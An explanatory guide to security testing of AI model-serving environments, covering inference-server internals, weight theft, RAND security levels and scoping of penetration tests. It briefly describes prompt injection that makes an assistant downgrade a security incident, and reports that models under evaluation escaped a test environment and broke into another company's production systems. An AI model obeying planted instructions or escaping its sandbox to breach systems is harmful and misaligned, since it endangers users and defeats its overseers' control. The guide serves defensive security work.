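# Penetration testing and security control assessment of AI production environments

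## What an AI production environment contains and how its security is tested

An AI production environment consists of the live systems a company uses to serve a model to users over the internet, and the storage, networks, build tools and accounts those systems depend on. It holds the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere. The environment also holds customers' data and the credentials its machines use to access one another.

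Security staff check an AI production environment in two main ways. In a penetration test, authorised testers attack it within agreed limits to learn which weaknesses a real attacker could exploit. In a control assessment, assessors check whether its safeguards, or controls, exist, suit their purpose and keep working. Both practices are much older than hosted AI models, and testers and assessors would look for most of the same things in a bank as in an AI company.

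### The path of one request

Open-source software gives a fair picture of how a hosted language model works inside. vLLM is a widely used inference server, the program that loads a model's weights onto processors and answers requests. The llm-d project spreads the work over many such servers. Google Cloud uses llm-d's routing component in a gateway design that its Vertex AI team has validated in production. The software company Red Hat (2026) traced one prompt through an llm-d cluster on Amazon's cloud, and the trace shows where an attacker might be positioned.

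The prompt first reaches a load balancer with a public address, which passes it to the gateway. The gateway is a proxy program that matches the web address in the request against a list of routes, one for each model service in the cluster. Because all the services share one gateway, someone who controlled it could read every customer's prompts and replies, or shut down the whole service.

Requests should also be authenticated at this point, but authentication has to be set up separately. The sample request in Red Hat's trace carries no credential. OpenVINO's *Security Considerations*, written for another inference server, recommends putting a proxy in front of the server for encryption and user authorisation. vLLM can require its own key, but its *Security* page warns that the key protects only some of the server's functions. Anyone who can reach the server can use others, including functions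 that run the model, pause it or replace its weights. An attacker who bypassed the gateway could therefore use the model for free, take it offline or change its behaviour without stealing a password. The remedy is a proxy that allows access only to the functions customers need.

The gateway then holds the request while a scheduler called the endpoint picker selects one of several copies of the inference server, favouring those with short queues and those that already hold cached work for the same opening text. Operators have to choose what happens if the picker stops responding. In Red Hat's example, the gateway falls back to ordinary load balancing, so an attacker who disabled the picker would mostly slow the service. With the stricter setting, the gateway drops the requests, so the same attack would cause an outage.

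Inside the chosen server, one process converts the text into tokens, the numbered word fragments that a model works on. A second process selects which requests to run at each step. Workers, one for each accelerator (usually a graphics processor, or GPU), do the computing, and each loads its share of the weights. vLLM's *Architecture Overview* gives the example of a model with 405 billion parameters, whose weights take up about 810 gigabytes and are split across 16 GPUs, with about 50 gigabytes on each. A thief who read one GPU's memory would get a sixteenth of the model. But each worker also needs a way to fetch its share when it starts, and a thief who gains that access may be able to fetch the rest. Traffic between the machines is also vulnerable, because vLLM leaves it insecure by default and relies on the operator to put the machines on an isolated network.

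The server also caches the model's intermediate results. Gordic explains in *Inside vLLM* that the model processes the whole prompt in a first pass and then produces one token per pass, storing its results for earlier tokens (the "keys" and "values" in "KV cache") to avoid recomputing them. vLLM stores these results in blocks of 16 tokens and labels each full block with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the block's tokens and the previous block's fingerprint. When a later request begins with the same text, the fingerprints match and the server reuses the blocks, by default even if the two requests come from different customers. Replies to matching prompts start sooner, and that timing difference can leak customer data. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) describes an attack that recovers other users' full prompts from a shared cache.

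The finished tokens become text again and stream back through the gateway, while the components write logs. In Red Hat's trace, the scheduler logs the request's identifier when the request arrives and when the response leaves, but none of the prompt. An engineer or investigator can use these entries to reconstruct the request's route. A provider that also logs prompts creates a second store of customer data. An attacker who can edit the logs can hide their other actions.

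Altered behaviour deserves particular attention because it can occur without any change to the weights. In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs degraded the responses of Anthropic's Claude models. According to InfoQ (2025), the bugs were in the underlying infrastructure, routing logic and compilation pipelines of a service that runs on three hardware platforms. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that complaints began in early August, but staff found them hard to distinguish from normal variation and opened an investigation only after they persisted into late August. The bugs were accidental, but subtle, deliberate tampering with serving software might go uninvestigated for a similar period.

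### The systems behind the server

A customer's request never touches most of the environment. Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026), in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, list model repositories, deployment pipelines, cloud services and overprivileged service accounts among the ordinary assets whose compromise can compromise an AI system. A service account is an identity that a program uses instead of a person. The main supporting systems, and what control of each would be worth, are roughly these:

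| System | What it does | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Weight storage | Holds the complete model files | The whole set of weights; altered behaviour, by swapping a file |
| Build pipeline | Turns source code into running software | Altered behaviour on every server at the next release, and a route to customer data |
| Package repository | Supplies ready-made components | The attacker's own code inside the inference server |
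| Secrets store | Keeps passwords, keys and certificates | Whatever those credentials open |
| Administration tools | Let staff restart, reconfigure and update servers | An outage or altered behaviour; often customer data |
| Cloud account | Controls the rented machines, storage and networks | All of the above, and free computing at the company's expense |

How far an attacker can get from any one of these components depends on the links between them. The scheduler in Red Hat's cluster runs under a service account that can read the list of servers and routes but cannot create, change or delete anything, so an attacker who hijacks it gains little beyond control of the routing. vLLM's defaults are looser. When it runs across several machines with Ray, a framework for distributing programs, it copies nearly all of the coordinating process's environment variables to the workers. Those variables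 can include storage keys and access tokens, so a credential meant for one machine may end up on all of them. vLLM also loads files from its cache directories without checking their integrity. Some of the file formats can contain executable code, so an attacker who can write to those directories may be able to take control of the server.

### Five kinds of assessment

People in the field use several names for security checks, sometimes loosely. A real flaw helps show how they differ. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2016* (2026), a record in a public database of flaws in open-source software, describes one in vLLM. When vLLM runs on several machines, it opens an internal messaging channel on every network interface of the main machine, including any that face outward.

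Many public flaws have a Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) identifier, such as CVE-2025-46570 for the cache-timing problem in vLLM. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10 using a fixed set of characteristics, such as whether an attack works over a network and whether it requires an account. Databases usually list the base score, which does not account for how a particular company has set up its systems.

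The messaging flaw scores 7.5, which counts as high. An attack works over the network, is easy, and requires no account or user action. The record's title is "Data exposure via ZeroMQ on multi-node vLLM deployment", but the score is based on a high loss of availability and no loss of confidentiality. A manager who read only the title would prepare for a data leak rather than an outage.

A **vulnerability scan** checks a system for signs of known flaws. A program compares the software versions and settings it finds with a database, and it would easily flag an affected copy of vLLM. Scans take little effort, but Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues (2008), in *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, warn that they often report flaws that do not exist. A scanner also rates each weakness separately, so it can miss several minor ones that are serious in combination, and it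 cannot match a flaw that nobody has catalogued. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (2026) reports failures of isolation and availability in vLLM and in SGLang, another inference server, from traffic consisting entirely of valid requests that used documented features.

A **penetration test** determines whether an attacker could use the weaknesses to achieve something that matters. The testers would try to reach the messaging channel from a position a real attacker might hold. The 7.5 hardly matters for this company if a firewall blocks them, but it matters a great deal if they can connect from a machine that a customer controls.

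A **security red-team exercise** tests whether the defenders would notice and stop a determined intruder. The team receives an objective, such as copying the weights, and picks its own route, usually without most of the defenders knowing. These exercises overlap with penetration testing, and Scarfone and colleagues include the defenders' ability to detect and respond among the things a penetration test can measure. In practice, a penetration test tries to cover an agreed set of systems fairly thoroughly, whereas a red team needs only one way in and may never touch the messaging channel.

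A **control assessment** examines the safeguard rather than the flaw. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose guidance many assessors follow, told Nextgov (*NIST Releases Final Cybersecurity Assessment Guidance*, 2022) that the aim is to determine "if the countermeasures are implemented and achieving the desired effect". Here the countermeasure is the firewall rule. Assessors would use records, interviews and tests to establish whether the rule exists on every machine, is the right one, and was also in force last spring.

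In a **certification audit**, an outside body decides whether a company meets a published standard, such as ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security. The auditor would look for a working process for finding and repairing flaws like this one, and might award the certificate without looking at a vLLM server. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes more demanding audits for the leading AI developers, in which third parties with deep access to non-public information would verify the companies' safety and security claims. The paper warns that such audits could decline into a "checkbox exercise", and that a conclusion about a fast-changing system can become misleading within days or weeks.

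### How this differs from prompting a model

In AI companies, "red teaming" often means writing prompts that try to draw harmful output from a model. A model's behavior has to be tested separately from the security of its files, because a model that refuses every dangerous request may still be stored in a folder that half the company can copy. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, a guide from an open project on AI security, distinguishes between conventional penetration testing, simulated attacks on the model itself, and checks that the model still performs to specification. These checks can reveal tampering with the model or its training data.

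Allahbakhsh and colleagues would count an attack as a penetration even if nobody breaks into a server, so long as there is a feasible attack path, a stated threat model and a violated objective. In their example, an assistant sorts security alerts. An attacker plants instructions in a document that the assistant later retrieves, and the assistant downgrades a serious incident. This definition is sensible for an organisation that has given an assistant real authority. But finding such a penetration does little to establish whether an outsider could steal the model's weights, which depends on storage, networks and credentials.

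The two kinds of test overlap where a model can run code. vLLM offers a demonstration tool that runs model-written code in a container, a walled-off environment for one program, but the container has no network isolation by default. A malicious prompt could lead the model to write code that contacts internal services, so a penetration tester has good reason to try attacking the infrastructure through prompts.

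### The four phases of a penetration test

The usual outline of a penetration test comes from Scarfone and colleagues' 2008 guide, NIST Special Publication 800-115. NIST's website still listed the original edition in March 2026. Its examples are dated, with file-transfer servers, wireless scanners and searches through rubbish bins, but its four phases do not depend on the technology. Because penetration tests are expensive and can damage live systems, Scarfone and colleagues suggest that one a year, with regular scans in between, may be sufficient. That may be too infrequent for a company that replaces its serving software many times a year, because most of the system will have changed within months of a test.

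In the **planning** phase the company and the testers settle the rules, obtain management's approval in writing and set goals. They attack nothing yet.

**Discovery** has two parts. The testers first find out which machines respond, which services and versions they run, and who works there. They then compare the results with vulnerability databases and their own experience. Doing this comparison by hand is slower than using a scanner but can find new or obscure weaknesses that a scanner would miss.

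In the **attack** phase, the testers try to exploit what they have found, and after a success they usually return to discovery. Suppose they gain control of one worker in a cluster that serves a model. Among the worker's environment variables, they find a storage key that gives access to the folder with the complete weights. Together, these unremarkable steps would let an attacker steal the model. The guide allows for tests that stop before an action that would cause damage, so the testers might prove that the key works by listing the files without copying them.

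**Reporting** runs alongside the other three phases. It begins with the written plan, continues with the testers' logs and periodic reports to administrators or managers, and ends with a document that describes each weakness, rates its risk and recommends a repair. If defenders notice a strange connection during the test, they can also use the logs to check whether it came from the testers.

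## Choosing the attacker and the level of protection to test against

A storage key left on one machine is a serious weakness if an outsider can take over that machine. It matters less if only three vetted administrators can reach the machine, and hardly at all if the key only opens files that are already public. The company therefore has to name an asset, an attacker and a required level of protection before it can test whether an environment is secure.

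Knowing the asset lets testers define a successful attack. The choice of attacker determines how much skill, time and inside access they should use. The level of protection sets the standard for passing. Without it, two assessors could find the same weakness and disagree about whether the system passes.

Companies mostly make these choices in private, with good reason, since a full account of their defences would help an intruder. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, argued that private choices are not enough when a theft could harm the public as well as the company, because everyone would then depend on one security team's view of the threat. The report drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and proposed a common scale.

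### RAND's attackers and their routes

The scale sorts attackers into five "operational capacities", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to these categories, so a system at SL3 can probably stop an OC3 attacker. Attackers in each category have all the abilities of weaker attackers, and each security level includes all the safeguards of the levels below it.

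| Level | Attacker it should stop | Resources for one operation | Testing that RAND adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | The company's own security team looks for flaws at least once a year |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | An accredited outside firm reviews and penetration-tests the system; staff face phishing drills; outsiders earn rewards for reporting flaws |
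| SL3 | Crime syndicates, corporate spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with sensitive access | Continuous penetration testing, including of buildings; attacks by an elite, well-funded outside team with source code and employee credentials |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state infrastructure | An outside team with experience of foreign intelligence services; repeated attempts to get data out of the weight storage |
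| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state infrastructure | A dedicated team hunts for unknown flaws that might affect the system |

The scheme also lists 38 attack vectors, or ways a thief could get closer to the weights. Many are ordinary, such as unpatched software, stolen passwords, badly configured storage and compromised suppliers. A few are specific to AI, including prompts that make a model run code, and distillation, in which an outsider trains an imitation on the model's answers. Others, such as bribery or an armed break-in, need no hacking.

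RAND found real cases for most of the attack routes. The breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, more than two years after a fix came out. A penetration test confined to the company's servers would have missed that flaw.

For each combination of route and attacker, the experts estimated the chance that one operation would succeed against an average technology company with SL1 protection. They used a scale from 1 to 5, where 1 means up to 20 per cent and 5 means more than 80 per cent. Tricking staff (social engineering) scores 3 even for an amateur. Bribing or recruiting an employee scores 1 for the two weakest attackers and 4 for OC3. Training a spy and getting them hired scores 1 for attackers up to OC3, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5.

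RAND's starting rule was to place each defence at the lowest level whose attacker scores above 1, so defences against bribery begin at SL3 and defences against planted recruits at SL4. A company can choose its test scenarios the same way. If it aims for SL2, it could leave out bribery, although insiders are among the biggest risks that remain for such a system.

In these scores, success means a useful step towards the weights, which may be far short of stealing them. Each score describes a single operation. If five amateurs independently try something that works 20 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. A company that attracts many weak attackers may therefore need better defences than the score for one of them suggests.

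The scores are also rough averages of opinion from 2024, and RAND expected the scores for AI-specific routes to change quickly. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND suspected it had underestimated state attackers, because many of its national-security interviewees said that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public.

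The scale is also limited to the theft, copying or imitation of weights. It leaves out tampering, outages and the loss of customers' data, so a company could meet SL4 and still leak its customers' prompts. The lists of safeguards are guidance, not a standard with a compliance scheme, so anyone claiming to be "at SL3" needs to explain who judged that and how.

### How the tests change from level to level

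At the lower levels, testers can imitate the attacker fairly directly. One skilled tester working for a few weeks has roughly the resources of an OC2 attacker. But an OC4 operation takes about 100 person-years and an OC5 operation takes thousands, and no company will buy a penetration test of that size. Ten people working for six months put in only five person-years.

From SL3 upwards, RAND has the outside testers start with the system's design, its source code and an employee's credentials, which a real attacker might spend months acquiring. The testers can also ask for any other access that would let them test a different part of the system. A test that starts from access an attacker might plausibly have gained is called an assumed breach. RAND uses this approach because defenders at this level must be prepared for an attacker who works for the company, has studied the system for longer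 than its developers, or knows of a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker has not yet found. An assumed breach shows much more about what an intruder could do once inside, though less about how they would first get in.

SL3 also changes what counts as a failure. It requires two independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely. SL4 requires four layers and SL5 requires eight. Testers attack each layer separately, and the system fails if any layer does, so defeating one layer at SL3 is a serious finding even if the other kept the weights safe. Without this rule, managers could reasonably put off the repair because nothing was stolen.

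At SL4, some tests start inside the protected storage environment that holds the weights and look for ways out. Software there keeps trying to copy itself and contact an internet address, while people search by hand for less obvious exits. If anything gets out, the isolation has a hole, almost regardless of how an intruder would have got in. The outside team also needs a track record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services, which probably leaves few firms to choose from. The dedicated search for unknown flaws at SL5 is more like a permanent research programme than a test with an end date.

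Control assessors can take pass criteria from the same lists. RAND allows 21 days for installing security updates on production systems at SL2, but only seven days for critical ones at SL3. A company that takes 14 days to install a critical update would meet the SL2 limit but not the SL3 one.

### What Anthropic chose in 2025

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) is a public example of a frontier developer making these choices. The company published it in May with the release of Claude Opus 4, its first model under the stricter safeguards of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which came from its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. The asset to be protected was the model's weights. The company's wider security programme covered customers' data and other intellectual property.

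The choice of attacker followed from the harm Anthropic feared. It could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Someone who stole the weights could seek that help without the company's filters or monitoring. The scope therefore included terrorists, criminal hackers, hacktivists, corporate espionage teams, and state-sponsored groups that use broad, untargeted techniques.

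Anthropic excluded two groups from the attackers it aimed to stop: state programmes that target the company specifically, and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. It expected further testing to confirm that the model would not make these attackers meaningfully more dangerous. Whether that justifies excluding them depends on which danger a company wants to prevent. A state that needs no help with weapons might still want the weights for commercial or military reasons, and a company worried about that would have to choose differently which attackers to exclude.

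The company also divided insiders into two groups. "Basic" insiders, who have no permanent or temporary access to systems that process the weights, were in scope. "Sophisticated" insiders, who have such access or can request it, were out of scope, as was any insider working for a state. Until 14 May 2025, according to Anthropic's list of revisions, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

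Although both levels are numbered 3, RAND's SL3 is stricter about insiders than ASL-3 was. RAND's example of an OC3 insider is a senior member of the research team, who would probably count as sophisticated under Anthropic's definition. Testers might start with a recruiter's account for ASL-3, but for SL3 they should also try the account of a researcher who works with the weights.

Anthropic considered six attack vectors. Four are ways in:

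- employees' laptops, phones and other devices
- suppliers of software, tools and cloud services
- physical attacks, including break-ins and coercion of staff
- internet-facing and cloud-hosted systems

The fifth is privilege escalation, in which someone with limited access gains more, and the sixth is getting the data out. Testers can combine these into a complete scenario, such as a stolen laptop that leads to an overprivileged account and then to an attempted download of the weights. The ASL-3 standard also called for independent checks of the threat model, audits of a sample of controls, and periodic broad tests by well-known red-teamers. The company said outside auditors had already suggested important improvements to the design, but it did not publish them.

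These choices are no longer a guide to Anthropic's commitments. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that the old policy tied each capability level to required safeguards, and that the company had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put them in place in time. Anthropic announced a reworked version in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026) and lists version 3.4, effective from 8 July 2026, as current. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) was organised around industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap and risk reports, with notes on the ASLs in an appendix.

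Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* includes weight security among the measures for blocking harmful actions by the company's own models. This makes the models another possible attacker, one that already works inside the environment. Anyone planning a test for the company now would need to base its scope on the policy in force and the latest risk report.

### Are a cloud provider's staff insiders?

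It was also debatable which attackers the 2025 scope included. Oliver Habryka (2025), who runs the online forum LessWrong, described the problem in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. Anthropic's policy committed it to strong protection against corporate espionage teams, but Claude was available in many regions of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, which suggested that copies of the weights were in many of those companies' data centres.

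Habryka argued that if a senior executive at one of them approved a theft, its team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines, and could alter the access logs or redirect a new copy of the service to a machine of its choosing. Data in a computer's memory is extremely difficult to protect from someone with that much access, and most of the protections Anthropic had recommended were not standard practice in data centres. Habryka concluded that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy.

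Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its cloud environments and had made no exceptions for the named providers. He could not discuss particular partnerships. According to Habryka, Clinton later wrote that the May exclusion of sophisticated insiders answered the concern.

A second Anthropic employee, whom Habryka calls Holden, also considered the scenario out of scope and doubted that cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners. Holden thought it natural to group everyone with authorised access together, whoever employed them, because defending against any of them raises similar problems. Habryka objected that this would expand "sophisticated insider" from perhaps 50 to 100 people to 2,000 to 3,000.

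Holden then narrowed the definition to people with authorised access to the weights themselves, and did not think thousands of people at partner companies had such access. But the policy referred to access to *systems that process* weights, and Holden was not sure why. The difference matters for a data-centre technician who can reach the machine but isn't authorised to access the weights. The technician could be a sophisticated insider, and so out of scope, under the policy's wording, but is in scope under Holden's reading, which means Anthropic should be able to stop the technician from stealing the weights. Holden guessed that such a person would find it quite difficult to extract the weights, but was not confident.

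The exchange did not settle whether the weights were safe. Habryka had inferred the conditions in the data centres from public information, and Anthropic offered assurances without test results. Habryka did not call the arrangement especially reckless, and estimated about a 6 per cent chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year.

The complaint about the wording is harder to dismiss, since two Anthropic employees and an attentive reader could not agree on what a short footnote covered. Defining the scope by access instead of employment would have avoided most of the argument. The scope could list separately those who can enter the server room, those who can log in to the host machine, and those who can authorise a copy of the weights. Each entry would also give testers a starting point.

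### A draft standard for the strongest attackers

RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), of the SL5 Task Force, have begun to specify its requirements in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. The non-profit group wants leading developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. The standard is meant to protect against RAND's OC5 attacker, which has 1,000 specialists and $1 billion.

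Thiergart and colleagues list more assets than RAND does. Besides the weights of the most capable models, their list includes research and software that would help a rival build similar models. It also includes the models' inputs, which an attacker could poison, and their outputs, which an attacker could use to train an imitation. Thiergart and colleagues want to protect all of these from tampering and disruption as well as theft. They also count misaligned AI models as a kind of insider threat, but leave specific defences against them to later versions.

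The document is version 0.1, a preliminary draft from March 2026. It concentrates on requirements that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and processors with new security features. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it as a supplement to NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls. So far it draws on ten of the catalogue's families, but not the one on assessment, which includes penetration testing. The draft does call for some component tests. A buyer would test a sample of AI processors before accepting a delivery, for example to confirm that they reject software without a valid signature.

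Some of the open questions could change the design. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can reliably detect poisoned data from a sophisticated attacker. They also doubt that long-distance links between sites can withstand attacks by a state.

For a company that sells access to a model over the internet, the bigger difficulty is that the draft describes a network for developing, training and internally using models. The network has no outside connections, and the weights sit in even more isolated enclaves. It is mainly intended for a developer close to automating its own AI research, for which using a model internally may be worth more than sales to customers. Nobody could yet test a public service against the whole draft, but a company could already use parts of it when ordering processors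 or planning a building.

### Two companies fill in the same table

Suppose a company of 15 people rents GPUs and serves an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, to law firms. A frontier developer serves a model that it has kept private. Their answers might look like this:

| | Small company | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | Clients' documents and prompts; an unaltered copy of the model; credentials and rented GPUs | The private weights first; customers' data and the model's behaviour as separate entries |
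| Attacker | OC2: one capable professional with several weeks and $10,000, perhaps using an ordinary customer account | OC3: ten professionals with $1 million, or an employee who can reach the weights; OC4 for future planning |
| Level | SL2 safeguards, adapted to protect data | SL3 for the weights now, with a dated plan for SL4 |
| Implied tests | A yearly internal review; an outside penetration test from the internet and from a customer account; phishing drills; a check of the model file against the publisher's fingerprint | Continuous penetration testing; an outside team with source code and a researcher's account; attempts to enter data centres; a separate test of each security layer; trial runs of the SL4 tests for getting data out |

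The small company can save money by not keeping its weights secret. RAND sees no value in securing individual copies of a model that is already public. The weights file still needs protection from tampering, because an attacker who replaced it could change the advice that the law firms receive. If the company later trained the model further on clients' documents, the new weights would be private and might reveal some of those documents' contents. The company would then have to fill in the first row again.

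The company should also consider testing against insiders, which the SL2 column leaves out. With only 15 employees, it may have two administrators who can read everything. It could add one test from SL3 by giving the outside firm an administrator's account for a few days, which would cost far less than adopting the whole level.

The frontier developer's hardest decision is how to handle state attackers in the meantime. If it chooses SL3, it accepts that a standard operation by a leading intelligence agency might succeed, and its senior managers should make that decision knowingly. Testers will probably find weaknesses that only such an agency could exploit. The developer can record these for the SL4 plan without treating each one as an emergency.

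Testers at either company might find a storage key on a machine that serves the model. If the key opens the weights, the frontier developer has an emergency. The small company's weights are files that anyone can download, so its testers should next check whether the key also opens the clients' documents.

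## Drawing the boundary and writing the rules of the test

Testers who find a storage key may try it only if the company agreed beforehand. The agreement consists of a scope, which lists the systems, goals and starting points of the test, and rules of engagement, which set out what the testers may do, when they must stop and whom they must tell. NIST (2008) describes these rules as "detailed guidelines and constraints" that the parties establish before a test begins, and Scarfone and colleagues provide a template. In *AI pentest scoping playbook*, the security blogger devansh combines the scope and rules in one document and expects it to be 10 to 20 pages long.

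### Which systems to include

A test of a hosted model can miss a route to the weights if it covers only the gateway and the inference servers. That scope is tempting because these components handle customers' requests, few teams need to prepare, and the testers can study each component closely. But suppose the build pipeline runs under a service account that can replace the software on every inference server, and half the engineers know its password. Three weeks of careful work on the servers might turn up nothing serious, and the report would be correct, but an intruder could still use the account to add code to the next release that steals the weights.

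devansh's list of common scoping mistakes includes leaving out the store of documents that an assistant searches and the pipeline that loads documents into it, and assuming that a model from an established provider makes the whole application safe. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was evaluating had escaped an isolated test environment through a weakness in a supporting service and then broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

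One way to find the missing systems is to start from a single inference server and trace its connections in both directions. The list should include anything that can change what the server runs, such as the package repository, the build pipeline, the administration tools and the cloud account. It should also include anything that receives data from the server, such as logs, backups or an outside monitoring service. The company may have good reasons to leave some of these out, but it should write those reasons down. In its advice on testing AI agents, OWASP AI Exchange treats gaps in coverage as findings, so readers of the report can see them.

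A test that covers many systems can still be short. Scarfone and colleagues point out that scanning a small sample of machines can be nearly as effective as scanning thousands, if administrators manage them centrally and set them up alike. For example, in a cluster of 300 inference servers built from one template, the testers could attack three and quickly check that the other 297 have the same software and settings.

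### What the testers should try to achieve

A company can ask testers to find as many weaknesses as possible or to achieve a specific objective, such as copying the model's weights. A broad search suits a new system that nobody has examined. Pursuing an objective shows how small weaknesses combine, and managers find the result easier to act on. The assessment firm Schellman suggests in *Considerations When Including AI Implementations in Penetration Testing* (2024) that the client start from the worst thing that could happen in its own system and have the testers simulate it.

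Each objective needs a harmless form of proof. Instead of having testers copy the model weights, the company can put a small marker file in the same folder, with the same permissions, and count reading it as success. Testing whether anyone would notice the full transfer requires a separate exercise. To prove that they could alter the model, testers can place a harmless changed file on a server that receives no customer traffic.

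### Whether misleading the model counts as breaking in

Allahbakhsh and colleagues define penetration as an attacker causing "AI-governed behavior that violates one or more operational objectives", provided the testers have stated what that attacker can do. This definition would cover a customer's assistant leaking documents, whether because someone stole a password or because someone hid an instruction in a web page that the assistant read.

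AI-governed behaviour is anything a learned model materially shapes, including answers, rankings and calls to other software. An operational objective is an outcome the system must preserve even under attack. Testers can check an objective such as "The assistant must not send a customer's documents to an outside address without the customer's approval", but "The assistant should be trustworthy" is too vague to test.

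The definition excludes failures that no attacker caused, such as the assistant garbling a summary on its own. It also excludes attacks that need access the assumed attacker lacks, such as permission to edit the weights when the attacker is an ordinary customer.

In Allahbakhsh and colleagues' procedure, testers work backwards from the objective to the model behaviour that affects it and the inputs an attacker could influence. They write down in advance what counts as failure. They first run the task without hostile content to confirm that the system normally gets it right. Then they add the hostile content and rerun the task many times, recording the model version, settings, retrieved documents and tool permissions. In their report, they connect the attacker's action to the harm and distinguish an attack that works only under particular settings from one that steers the model without violating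 any objective.

The repetition matters because a model may give different outputs for the same input. Suppose an attack succeeds in 5 per cent of independent attempts. A team that makes 20 attempts has about a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of seeing at least one success, and it would need 59 attempts to raise that chance to 95 per cent. Running every scenario 59 times can use a lot of accelerator time when the model is large and the tasks are long, so the contract should state who pays for it.

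Such attacks arguably belong in the penetration test. An intruder might use the model to reach something on the network. If separate teams test the model and the servers, each may assume that the other has covered the connection between them. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends combining the two kinds of testing for AI agents, because the software that links an agent to its tools can also have ordinary web flaws.

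The case for a separate test is mostly practical. Someone who is good at finding badly configured cloud storage may know little about language models. The evidence also differs, because a stolen key either opens the folder or doesn't, while an induced behaviour is measured by how often it succeeds. Much also depends on who writes the objectives. If they are loose enough, almost any bad answer an attacker provokes counts as a "penetration", and a customer reading the report could have trouble telling whether the weights were ever at risk. Allahbakhsh and colleagues' proposal is conceptual, so it offers little guidance on how much time the added work would take from the rest of a test.

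A reasonable compromise is to include induced behaviour when the model has access to something the penetration test is meant to protect, such as customers' documents or an internal network. Another team can test whether the model will write a dangerous recipe. Bypassing the model also makes part of the testers' work easier. OWASP AI Exchange advises sending forged tool requests directly to the layer that checks permissions. If that layer blocks every request for another customer's documents, whoever sends it, it matters much less how often an attacker can get the model to make one.

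Permission to attack a list of servers doesn't obviously cover planting a document, creating a fake support ticket or getting an assistant to use a tool, so the company has to authorise these actions explicitly. Allahbakhsh and colleagues want the scope to specify which of them the testers may take.

### Starting access and what people know

A test that starts from the internet or an ordinary customer account covers every defense an outsider would have to get past, but the testers may use up the whole budget on the outermost ones. An assumed-breach test avoids this by starting from an employee's account or a foothold on one server.

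The company can combine the two by giving each starting point a fixed number of days and moving the testers inwards when the days run out. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) has a similar arrangement for banks and other financial firms. It covers threat-led penetration testing, in which testers imitate attackers who are likely to target the firm. If the testers get stuck, the firm can give them a "leg-up" of information or access, provided the supervising authority agrees. An AI company could do the same without a supervisor, as long as the report records where the testers had help.

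Testers who know nothing about the system see roughly what an outsider sees. They also spend paid days working out what they could have learned from a diagram in an hour, and they may miss a component. It makes sense for most AI companies to give testers the design documents and source code. The test loses little or no realism if the assumed attacker is an employee or has months to prepare. If the company wants to know what outsiders can discover, it can withhold this material for the first two days.

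The company must also choose whether to tell its defenders about the test. The European Commission wants tests of financial firms kept secret from all staff except a small control team, because people who expect an attack are more alert than usual. An announced test is safer and lets the engineers answer questions, but it can't show whether anyone would have noticed a real intruder. A company that has never tested its environment should probably announce the test, since it will find enough to repair without secrecy.

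### The live service or a copy

Scarfone and colleagues list three factors to weigh when deciding whether to test the live system or a copy: the possible harm to the live service, the chance that testers will see personal data, and how closely the copy resembles the original. A technique likely to cause an outage should be tried on a copy. But copies usually differ from the live system in some respects, so testers who use them can miss weaknesses.

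The differences can be large for AI systems because a faithful copy is expensive. Copying a model that runs on 16 GPUs takes up another 16 that could be serving customers. A company might save money by running a smaller model on one machine. That copy would never open vLLM's messaging channel between machines, so testers could not find the flaw described earlier. They also could not find leaks between customers in a copy with only one user, and a copy on a different kind of processor may run different code.

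The European Commission's rules require tests on live production systems, even though the Commission lists crashes, outages and the loss or disclosure of data among the risks. As a compromise, an AI company can take one production server out of customer traffic and test that. The server has the same software, weights and network connections as the others, but a crash there doesn't interrupt anyone's work. On the live service, the testers can limit themselves to low-risk work, such as checking permissions and trying to read marker files.

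The server still shares storage and networks with the live service, so the company has to limit what the testers change. It should also record fingerprints of the weights and software beforehand and compare them afterwards. Running a small quality test of the model's answers before and after could reveal subtler damage.

### How long the test should last

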